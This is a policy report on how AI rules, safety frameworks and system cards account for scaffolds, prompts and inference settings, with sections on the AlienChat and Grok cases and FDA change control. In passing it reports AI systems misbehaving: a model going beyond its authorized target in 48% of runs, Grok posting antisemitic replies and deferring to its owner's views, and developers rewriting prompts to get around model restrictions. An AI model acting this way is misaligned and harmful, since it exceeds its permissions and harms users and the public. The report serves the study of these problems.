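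The scheduled six-month update would be due at about the same time if the model were still among the developer's most capable. The chapter doesn't require the small company to test anything, warn the developer or share unpublished code. The company also hasn't become a model provider under the one-third rule. If the *developer* had launched the same scaffold as a product, it would have had to complete steps 3 and 4 before the launch, though it could have used the short grace period for delivering the report.

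The company policies lead to different results, depending on which of the three companies made the model:

| Document | What the developer must do about the scaffold | By when |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report if the change is material | A "reasonable" time after learning of it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Reassess its tests as needed | No fixed date |
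| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Cover the model's risks in the next Risk Report | Up to about seven months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Detect whether the model has reached a critical capability level | Largely the company's judgment |

The seven months come from Anthropic's timing rules. A Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can come six months after the first is published. If the scaffold appears just after the date the first report describes, Anthropic could wait about seven months before publishing a report that has to account for it. Anthropic would probably act sooner if the scaffold were plainly dangerous, but the policy doesn't require an earlier report.

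For now, the Code gives the firmest answer for models on the EU market, and it is the only one of the four documents that ties the duty to a law with fines. Its weak point is the word "reasonable", which the AI Office could interpret as five weeks and a developer preparing its next release could interpret as three months.

### Whether developers can foresee enough

One objection to holding developers responsible for scaffolds is that somebody will always write one the developer hasn't thought of. Tests run in February can't include a technique invented in September. Making the developer responsible for every scaffold would give it an unlimited duty, but limiting that duty to scaffolds it could foresee would leave out the most surprising ones.

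The problem may be smaller for capabilities, because a developer doesn't have to predict a particular scaffold if one of its own gets similar results. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own fairly simple scaffolds, which suggests that a few good general-purpose scaffolds can stand in for many others. But METR tested only two models, and testers would also need to vary the inference budget.

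To deal with the remaining uncertainty, Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The Code gives no figure and requires only that the margin be "appropriate". OpenAI describes one way of applying this idea, in which it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

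Periodic retesting is the other reply, and the size of the margin determines how often it has to happen. Suppose better scaffolds double a model's score every $d$ months. If the score is now $s$ and the limit is $L$, the model reaches the limit after

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{L}{s}$$

months. In the example, $d=6$ and $L=50\%$.

| Current score | Months until the model reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13.9 |
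| 20% | 7.9 |
| 30% | 4.4 |
| 40% | 1.9 |

At release, when the score is 20%, testing every six months is often enough. After the new scaffold appears, the developer has to test again within two months or add safeguards before then. At this pace, a developer that tests only every six months should act as soon as the score passes 25%, which is half the limit.

The pace in this calculation is invented, and real progress is less regular. A single scaffold can double a score overnight, and a percentage can't keep doubling for long. Retesting helps only if the testers look for new scaffolds, because repeating February's test in September would give roughly the same result. Still, the calculation shows why a fixed interval is a poor substitute for a margin, and why a developer close to a limit needs an event-based trigger like the one in Measure 7.6.

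Margins work less well for tendencies than for capabilities. Testing with the best known scaffold gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but no single scaffold is best for measuring its tendencies. Gringras found that the same scaffold can improve one model's behavior and worsen another's. Appendix 3.2 also covers tendencies, so a developer might test several typical scaffolds and report the worst result. This would still miss a lot, and monitoring the model's behavior in real products is probably more useful.

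The company running the tests has an interest in the results, and it also decides which scaffolds were foreseeable, how large the margin should be and whether a change is material. As a partial check, the Code requires the developer in most cases to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators could try a new scaffold on both, and the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Anthropic's own policy requires outside review only if a report both covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it.

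Developers don't have to assess all of the thousands of new scaffolds that appear every year. A short automated test can identify the few that make a material difference, and signatories need not repeat work that is still valid. Developers can also test one strong scaffold of each common kind and treat weaker ones as covered.

None of these replies works as well for open weights. If the model in the example were available for download, the developer could still learn from a retest in September that the score had doubled, but it couldn't add a filter to other people's copies or withdraw them. The developer's margin at release would have to cover every improvement in scaffolds for as long as people use the model, not just those expected before the next test.

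## Which configuration model cards and system cards describe

Most of what the public learns about a developer's safety tests comes from the model card or system card that the developer publishes with a new model. An app builder who reads it needs to know whether the scores apply to the version on sale. That depends on the scaffold, tools, number of attempts, reasoning effort, sampling settings and filters used for each score, and developers report these unevenly.

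### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that would accompany a trained model and record its intended use, the data its developers had used, and how well it worked for different groups of people. The template already included one setting outside the weights, the decision threshold. For one example, a program that detects smiles in photographs, this was the score above which the program reported a smile.

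OpenAI published model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 but called its 2023 document for GPT-4 a system card, explaining that it often considered the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Google kept the name "model card", although Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also covers filters that belong to the product. xAI titled its 2026 document *Grok 4.20 System Card* but called it a "model card" in the introduction.

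Documents with the same name can differ in what they cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes "two configurations" of one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI documents GPT-6.1 Terra only in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google has a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it had announced as a reasoning mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

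The configuration a card describes can also change between chapters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on jailbreaks, a test with a broken search tool, and a simulation based on OpenAI staff's work in Codex, the company's coding agent. A jailbreak score may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in the Codex simulation.

### The conditions behind a score

The table below lists the conditions stated next to some recent results. Footnotes and system cards supply some of the missing conditions. The Claude and Gemini figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the GPT-6 Astra figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

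| Result | Effort or budget | Safeguards | Scaffold, tools, attempts, sampling | Could any app builder get this configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, coding (FrontierCode 2.0): 49.1% | Extra-high effort | On | Not given | Yes, apart from the scaffold |
| Mythos 5.2, hacking (CyScenarioBench): 76.3% | Highest available effort | Fewer than Fable's | Not given | No, approved customers only |
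| GPT-6 Astra, computer use (OSWorld 2.0): 72.6% | About 40 minutes per task | Not given | Not given | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, going beyond the authorized target: 0% | Not given | Off for the older model, not given for Astra | Not given | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, coding (FrontierCode 2.0): 41.1% | Medium effort | Not given | Not given | Not at launch |

The two coding scores come from the same row of Anthropic's comparison, but the models ran at different effort levels, and Carbon could have run at a higher one. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran it with "high" reasoning. Some of the eight-point gap may come from this setting, though more effort doesn't always improve results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 first gave "max" as the effort level at which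 the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Two days later Anthropic corrected this to "high". It also corrected figures in three sections that had mislabeled the configuration as "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

Carbon had no model card when Google announced it on October 28, or for some time afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries up to November 5, includes Gemini 4 Argon but not Carbon. At first only selected cybersecurity defenders could use Carbon, so Google may have been waiting for the wider release to publish a card. Google also published a much longer document on Argon, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on safeguards at inference and on elicitation.

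Google's older *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* describes its test configuration in a few lines. Unless noted otherwise, scores came from single attempts without majority voting. The tests used a public API with default sampling, and the document lists the exact model versions. An app builder could repeat those tests. Anthropic's cards also state general defaults. For Fable 5, these were maximum effort, default sampling and five trials, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). An app builder who chose a lower effort to save money would be using a different configuration.

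### Scores from the version with fewer safeguards

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) calls Fable and Mythos "models" and, two paragraphs later, "the same underlying model". On one science test, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the additional filters made almost no difference. But for two hacking tests and one protein design test, the column headed "Fable 5.2" contains only Mythos scores.

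This makes sense for a safety assessment, which has to find out what the model can do without its filters. It is less helpful to an app builder who buys Fable. Suppose the filters block a share $r$ of the tasks, the model solves a share $s$ of the rest, and a weaker fallback model solves a share $f$ of the blocked ones. The success rate is then

$$S=(1-r)\,s+r\,f$$

If the filters blocked half the tasks in the hacking test and Fable solved the rest at the same 76.3% rate, it would solve $0.5\times76.3\%\approx38\%$ of all tasks with no fallback. With a fallback that solved 40% of the blocked tasks, the total would be about 58%. The blocking rate and the fallback's 40% are invented, and the real rates could be quite different. The app builder would have to measure both, and would get the higher total only after configuring the fallback.

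OpenAI's safety comparison has a similar problem. The company tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they were allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. The sentence reporting these results doesn't establish that both models were tested under the same conditions, though they presumably were. The 0% result also means little without the number of runs $n$. If there are no failures in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, or 3% for 100 runs. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

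### Attempts and tools in safety tests

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, checked eight developers' reports on their 2025 models for the elicitation methods in the EU Code. It found no mention of these methods in the five reports on Llama 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek's R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, though the developers may have used some without reporting them. The other three reports differed considerably from one another.

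| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 in a virology test | 12 in hacking tests | 10 to 50 in hacking tests, 50 in deception tests |
| Tools | Hacking and weapons tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries in one hacking test | "Where relevant", without naming the tests | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
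| Version trained not to refuse | Weapons tests | "Where relevant", without naming the tests | Not listed |

The number of attempts alone can make such scores impossible to compare. If one success counts as a pass, a model with a 10% chance per attempt scores 41% with 5 attempts, 72% with 12 and 99.5% with 50.

How a tester divides the time also matters. For AI research tasks, Google reported either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, but the first gives the model more attempts and the second gives it more time for each. A card that stated only the total would not show which division was used.

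### Agents have less documentation than models

A model's card doesn't document an agent built on that model, because the agent has its own scaffold, permissions and connected accounts. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first public database of agents in use. It found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety.

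The newer edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents in more depth, with separate categories for evaluation and safety. It again found that most developers share little information about either, even after a year in which agents became ordinary products.

A model's documentation can also make an agent look better documented than it is. For one Google agent, the AI Agent Index lists guardrails that belong to the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, such as training it to recognize high-stakes actions. That training stays with the model in any product, but it doesn't determine which accounts an agent can open or when a person has to approve a payment. A bank deploying the agent would need to know both.

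### The case for disclosing the scaffold

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* sensibly proposes that an outside reader of a system card should be able to trace a safety claim from the measured behavior to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If the card omits the configuration, the reader can't tell which system's behavior the developer measured. That omission also limits outside reviews such as Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was without testing the models.

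Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that agents' scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the scaffold is known. For example, when a tool fails, the scaffold determines how many steps pass before the model sees the error, and a better model causes fewer errors but still can't react until then.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The design favored a large ratio, because they chose models with similar scores but scaffolds that ranged from a bare loop to one with self-checks and rollback. The ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is one solved task in 200 attempts. They don't present the 7.8 ratio as universal.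 The experiment does support the weaker finding that a scaffold can matter as much as the differences between models that buyers care about, which is enough for the argument for disclosure.

They propose that every benchmark submission for agents include a "Harness Card" with seven headings. The version of Huyut's simulated bank with a reviewer might have this one:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Execution | Simulated bank, up to 20 steps |
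| Tools | Account lookups, refunds, transfers, loan withdrawals |
| Context | Full operations manual in the prompt |
| Scheduling | Plain tool loop |
| Observability | Log of all actions and messages |
| Verification | A second copy of the model reviews actions and messages |
| Governance | The bank's software never stops a forbidden action |

For a hosted model, the card should also state the effort level and which safety filters were on. Disclosure alone doesn't make a comparison fair, so Zhang and colleagues want testers either to run all models in one scaffold or to vary models and scaffolds together, with at least two of each. Their recommendations are addressed to researchers, benchmark designers and engineers. Making disclosure mandatory would fall to legislators or regulators.

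### The Model Documentation Form as a minimum

EU law requires developers to document their models, and the Code of Practice's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. The form has entries for the model's architecture, size, release date, license, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use. App builders receive some of this information, and the AI Office and national authorities can request the rest. A signatory must keep the form up to date and retain old versions for ten years.

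In two entries that come close to covering the inference layers, the developer describes the kinds of AI system that can include the model and the technical means of integrating it, such as instructions and tools. But the form doesn't require the developer to state which scaffold, effort level or number of attempts produced its published scores, so a developer could complete the form without supplying any of the information marked "not given" in the first table.

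The Act requires more documentation for models with systemic risk. It must include evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, a description of how the software components fit together. This documentation goes to the authorities, so it doesn't help an app builder choose a model.

One can fairly argue that the law already requires somewhat more than the form does. Under Article 53, the information for app builders must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A hacking score from a version they can't buy, or a coding score from a scaffold they don't have, arguably doesn't give them that understanding. The AI Office could settle the matter by adding an entry to the form for the configuration behind each score the developer publishes.

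### Competitors and constant change

Companies have commercial reasons to resist disclosure. Zhang and colleagues expect vendors to compete on scaffolds, and a developer that spent months working out how to manage an agent's context won't want to publish its method. But most of the seven headings cover settings, and competitors learn little from knowing that a test allowed twelve attempts and a terminal. Details about filters could help people get around them, but a card can state that a filter was on without explaining how it works.

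A summary may still not be enough to reproduce a score. Gringras's experiments showed that the wording of review instructions matters a lot, so an entry such as "with review" leaves out important detail. A developer that wants to keep its prompts secret could publish a second score from a public scaffold, or let an independent evaluator use the private scaffold. Both cost money, but publishing a second score is probably cheaper for a small company.

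Disclosure also doesn't stop a developer from trying many scaffolds and publishing the best result, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave open. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of two points. The highest score will on average be about three points too high, which is as large as many gains that papers present as progress. The developer would need to state on the card how many scaffolds it tried.

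Disclosures that describe a product soon go out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and scaffolds can change between releases. But a record of a past test stays correct if it includes the date and the versions tested. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep change logs for their system cards, so adding a few lines per score wouldn't be much of a burden.

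Frequent change makes the record more useful. OpenAI updated the Codex scaffold when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and announced that the two together completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as before on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. On OSWorld 2.0, the company estimated from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol takes 75, also a factor of 1.9. The tests differ, so the matching ratios don't show that the new scaffold added nothing. But an app builder who uses Astra in a different scaffold can't work out from these figures how much of the speedup will carry over.

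## Two system-prompt cases: AlienChat and Grok

A system card can state which configuration the developer tested. After an incident, someone has to work out which part of a configuration caused the harm, and the companies involved may disagree. Courts in Shanghai convicted two people who built the companion app AlienChat on another company's model. xAI, which makes both the chatbot Grok and its underlying model, blamed its own prompts and code for two episodes of offensive posts.

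### The AlienChat prosecution

AlienChat, an app that went online in mid-2023, used a language model from abroad to let paying members chat with AI characters. By April 2024, when police detained its two main developers and operators, it had more than 116,000 registered users and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees, according to Cao's *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (2026).

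In September 2025, a district court sentenced them to four years and 18 months in prison for producing obscene materials for profit. The offense comes from Article 363 of China's Criminal Law, as the legal technology company HaystackID notes. On December 3, 2026, an appeal court kept both sentences but changed the offense to producing *and disseminating* such materials. The authorities had disagreed about the charge from the start, as the Beijing News journalist 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, reports:

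| Stage | Offense |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain the main defendant | Producing |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating; illegal use of networks |
| Police refer the case to prosecutors | Producing; illegal use of networks |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating |
| Trial verdict | Producing |
| Appeal verdict | Producing and disseminating |

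"Disseminating" fits anyone who runs a service that delivers obscene text. To decide whether the developers were also "producing" it, a court has to decide who made the text, and therefore how much their prompt contributed. A defendant's family and a defense lawyer reported the appeal verdict, without the court's reasons for combining "producing" and "disseminating".

The trial court relied heavily on the system prompt. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, the prompt contained phrases such as "explicit sexual content is allowed", which the court took as proof of intent. The developers' review mechanism checked only the characters' background stories, not what users typed or what the model answered. The developers promoted the app by ranking characters by popularity and rewarding the people who wrote them.

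Investigators sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users. Cao reports that the court also cited evidence that the model wouldn't have *kept* producing obscene content if the developers hadn't repeatedly changed the prompt. The court concluded that the developers had played a decisive role in producing the content.

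The defense replied that the foreign models of the time were prone to explicit answers anyway. A defense lawyer told the South China Morning Post (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026) that technical experts supported this, and that the prompt was meant to make the chatbot more intelligent and better at meeting emotional needs. But the same lawyer said the prompt described explicit sexual content as "expected", which makes an innocent purpose hard to believe. The lawyer also argued that users had steered the private conversations themselves. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that developers at most help users generate pornography, and that it is questionable to punish the helpers when nobody charges the users.

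A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, answered this objection in a similar case. Six people had rewritten system prompts to get around a model's restrictions and added an image-generation function. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026) reports that the court accepted that users chose the characters and typed the requests. But the court found that the defendants had substantial control over the output and had directly caused it, because users could act only within a framework the defendants had built. The judge added that generative models usually come with safety filters and are not in themselves criminal tools. The six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

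### China's rules for services offered to the public

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in China. AlienChat had launched a few months earlier, but the trial court found that its developers knew about the measures and still did not carry out a security assessment or file anything with the authorities.

The measures make a provider responsible, as the producer, for the content its service generates, and the Shanghai court cited this responsibility. According to the law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2023), a company may count as providing the service even if it calls another company's model through an API or wraps an existing AI product in its own. So the prompt, the filters and the weights all matter to the provider's duties, because each affects what the service produces. Sun and colleagues' definition, by contrast, places the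 prompt outside the model.

A model's maker has no duties under the measures while it only develops the model and doesn't offer it to the public. It can acquire them in several ways:

- The maker may run its own public chatbot, or offer the model through an API. The definition of a provider covers services offered through a programmable interface, according to the Library of Congress (2023).
- A maker that sells only to businesses may still be covered if those businesses use the model to serve the public, as Han Kun points out.
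- Separate rules on synthetic media require some "technical supporters" to file their algorithms, as well as the companies that provide the service, as 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, explain.

China has a full filing procedure for services that could influence public opinion. A simpler registration covers public services that directly call an already filed model, according to guidance from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*). An app builder can therefore rely partly on the model maker's filing, but not if the app uses a foreign model that nobody has filed in China. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing and 481 applications had registered, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

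The measures also require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it and correct the cause, for instance by further training the model. An app builder without access to the weights can't retrain the model, but it can change the prompt, add a filter or switch to another model. AlienChat's developers could have done any of these.

Since July 15, 2026, China has also had special rules for AI that maintains an emotional relationship with its users (段, 王 et al., 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew user-created agents before the rules took effect. These agents were a layer that outsiders wrote, but the two companies might have had to answer for it as providers of the service.

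### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok answers users who mention it in posts on the social network X. In May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. The change instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The replies largely stopped within hours. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

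On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI attributed this to an update in the code that prepares the bot's input, and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The update had accidentally restored old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. These instructions were active for about 16 hours. xAI said Grok then echoed extremist views in threads that contained them. The company switched off Grok's text replies, removed the old code and restructured the system.

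The old instructions may not have been the only cause. Published prompts show that two days earlier xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on July 8 but didn't list it among the causes.

Regulators reacted to the posts and paid little attention to which layer had failed. A Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's replies, which prosecutors considered insulting to President Erdoğan and others. Poland's digital minister said the country would report xAI to the European Commission, which was in contact with X. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2, so they did not require xAI to report either incident.

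### One company or two

In both cases, instructions around the model were blamed. For AlienChat, this determined who went to prison. The foreign model's maker was not a defendant, and AlienChat's developers would have benefited from showing that the weights were at fault. In the Grok case, xAI controlled the weights, the prompt and the code, and had owned X since March 2025, so it was responsible whichever layer had failed. The explanation mainly affected what it had to fix.

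The explanation still had commercial value for xAI. A prompt takes minutes to change, while retraining a model is slow and expensive. xAI also sells access to its models, and if only the bot's instructions were at fault, app builders who used the same weights had nothing to fix. Both xAI and AlienChat's developers stood to benefit from their explanations, which is a good reason to test those claims with experiments.

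### Separating the prompt from the model

AlienChat's defense asked for an experiment to test whether identical prompts would *necessarily* lead to pornographic content. That standard is too strict because decoding is random. A prompt that raises the share of obscene chats from 2% to 29% has caused most of the obscene ones, even though 71% of chats stay clean.

A better experiment varies the prompt and the model separately. Only the 29% in this table comes from the case, and the other figures are invented.

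| | Neutral prompt | App's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| App's model | 2% | 29% |
| Another model | 1% | 3% |

Switching from the other model to the app's model adds 1 point under the neutral prompt. Switching to the app's prompt adds 2 points on the other model. Changing both adds 28, so most of the increase comes from the combination:

$$28-1-2=25$$

Someone who tested only the app's model, with and without the app's prompt, would see a 27-point rise and blame the prompt. Someone who compared the models using only the app's prompt would see a 26-point difference and blame the weights. Both would be right that the harm mostly disappears without the part they blamed. If the other model had also reached 27% with the app's prompt, the combined effect would shrink to 1 point, and there would be little reason to single out the app's model. Several comparison models are better than one because a single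 model could be unusually strict.

The Shanghai court's finding about repeated prompt changes concerns the top row of the table, and the defense's claim that the model was prone to explicit answers concerns the top left cell. Both could be true. If the model had produced obscene chats 25% of the time with a neutral prompt, the app's prompt would have added only 4 percentage points. The prompt's actual effect can't be determined from the 29% alone, because the sample contained only chats from the finished app.

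Testers would need the exact prompt, model version and decoding settings used at the time. They should start new conversations with simulated users, because the app's prompt had already influenced the earlier answers in the old logs. About 350 independent chats per cell would usually be enough to distinguish 29% from 20%. The model version may be the hardest to get, since developers retire hosted models, sometimes before a case reaches an appeal court.

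xAI did run experiments of this sort on Grok. It removed instructions to find the lines responsible for the July posts, which is evidence that the lines mattered for that model. It doesn't show that another model would have reacted in the same way. In May, the prompt asked for a particular political answer, and most models would probably have obeyed to some extent. The July lines were much milder than the posts that followed, so the weights, or the extremist threads Grok was reading, plausibly contributed more. Outsiders could test this by giving several models the published lines and the same threads. The models would probably differ, as they did when Gringras gave them all the same strict review instructions.

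### Whether a capable model shares the blame

The ability to produce harmful output should not by itself make a model's maker share the blame, because nearly every general-purpose model can write explicit or hateful text under some prompt. AlienChat's prompt would have had no effect without that ability, and the maker could have trained the model to refuse more firmly. But if the ability were enough, makers would be responsible for almost everything that anyone did with their models, and the people who wrote the prompts would have less reason to be careful.

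Chinese civil law requires more for liability than the ability to cause harm. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court told judges to base liability for harm from AI on fault, unless another law provides otherwise. Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that judges should consider the precautions a party took and its ability to foresee and control the risk. In an earlier case that illustrates how this can work, an app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and "promised" 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim against the company that developed and ran the app.

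A company can also face criminal prosecution under German law if it tolerates people misusing AI to create child sexual abuse material, according to research described in the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*. On this approach, AlienChat's model maker would be more exposed to prosecution if it had known about the app and kept selling it access to the model.

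A reasonable test is how much prompting it takes to get harmful output from the model. If an ordinary prompt produces it, or a mildly leading one that wouldn't produce it in comparable models, the model's maker should share the blame. If the prompt's writer explicitly requested the harmful output, the writer bears most of the responsibility. AlienChat's prompt called for explicit content, so the case against the model's maker looks weak unless the model behaved much the same with a neutral prompt. The case against Grok's model in July is stronger under this test.

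Fixing a behavior by changing the prompt doesn't prove that the prompt caused it. A week after the July posts, xAI acknowledged that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's or the company's views when users asked for its opinion. xAI fixed this by editing the system prompt, but the tendency seems to have come at least partly from the model's reasoning about who had made it. App developers who used Grok 4 with their own prompts wouldn't have received the fix automatically.

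## How medical, aviation and bank regulators handle changed products

When xAI changed Grok 4's behavior by editing a prompt, it didn't need anyone's approval. A company that changes a certified aircraft or an authorized medical device often needs approval, and bank supervisors expect banks to recheck a model after changing it. These regulators decided long ago which changes are large enough to need a new review and who is responsible when an outsider makes them. Some of their approaches would also work for inference layers.

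### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device for a particular use. Software counts as a device if it is meant, for instance, to diagnose or treat disease. The manufacturer must generally apply again before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It usually only has to document smaller changes.

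This is awkward for software that improves with retraining. In December 2022, Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The plan covers future changes that would otherwise need a new application. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan for AI software should have three parts:

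- Description of modifications: a limited number of specific changes, how well the changed device should perform, and whether every device will get the same update.
- Modification protocol: how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with the pass mark fixed in advance.
- Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the planned tests keep the risks under control.

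The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept this structure.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained model that passes the planned tests can go straight to hospitals with updated labeling.

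In a second version of the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but has to apply again, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

The FDA leaves the figures in this example open. Suppose the original software detects 92% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points, which puts the floor at 89%. The retrained model detects 91% of the emergencies in a test. To rule out luck at the usual 5% level, the lower end of the margin of error also has to be above the floor:

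$$0.91-1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.91\times0.09}{n}}>0.89$$

The model passes with $n=1{,}000$ emergencies in the test, where the left side is 89.5%, but would fail with only 200, because the left side drops to 87.7%. The manufacturer needs about 555 emergencies to pass.

A planned change can still fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't test it as the plan specifies. For example, a manufacturer that retrains software for recommending ventilator settings, as planned, needs a new application if it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. A change of users can also fall outside the plan. A plan for software that analyzes skin lesions covers use on more smartphones with adequate cameras, but not a version for patients instead of clinicians.

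If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized. These plans are optional, and most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use them, according to a study of plans from 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, as reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

### Prompts and outside models in medical devices

The FDA regulates the finished device, which avoids one of the problems in the EU's rules. Nobody has to decide whether a prompt is part of the model before deciding whether a new prompt needs a review.

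The agency is now considering how to apply this to devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 and took comments until October 19 (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The paper isn't guidance and doesn't change policy. Under its approach, testers would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not just the underlying model (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

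Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the parts that the FDA expects to change after release: the model, prompts, retrieval, guardrails, the user interface and the "orchestration logic", which is roughly what a scaffold does. After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the tests it ran before the device went on sale and compare the results. Any further requirements are undecided. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from an internal record to FDA authorization before the change takes effect.

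Change control plans would suit some of these changes better than others. A manufacturer could plan to add new clinical guidelines to its document store every month and specify the test each update has to pass. It can't describe next year's prompt edits in the same detail, since many will be meant to fix problems nobody has seen yet. Hall Render points out this tension between plans for defined changes and systems that are hard to specify in advance.

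Some changes also happen without any decision by the manufacturer. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that under the current quality rules a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative device can drift without a design change. For example, a model developer might update a hosted model that the device depends on.

In that case the manufacturer is still responsible for the device. The FDA asked for comments on how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, including test results, known failures and commitments about updates. Manufacturers could refer to this file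 in their own applications with the developer's permission. The file would give FDA reviewers information that the manufacturer may never see, but it wouldn't mean that the FDA had approved the model for medical use.

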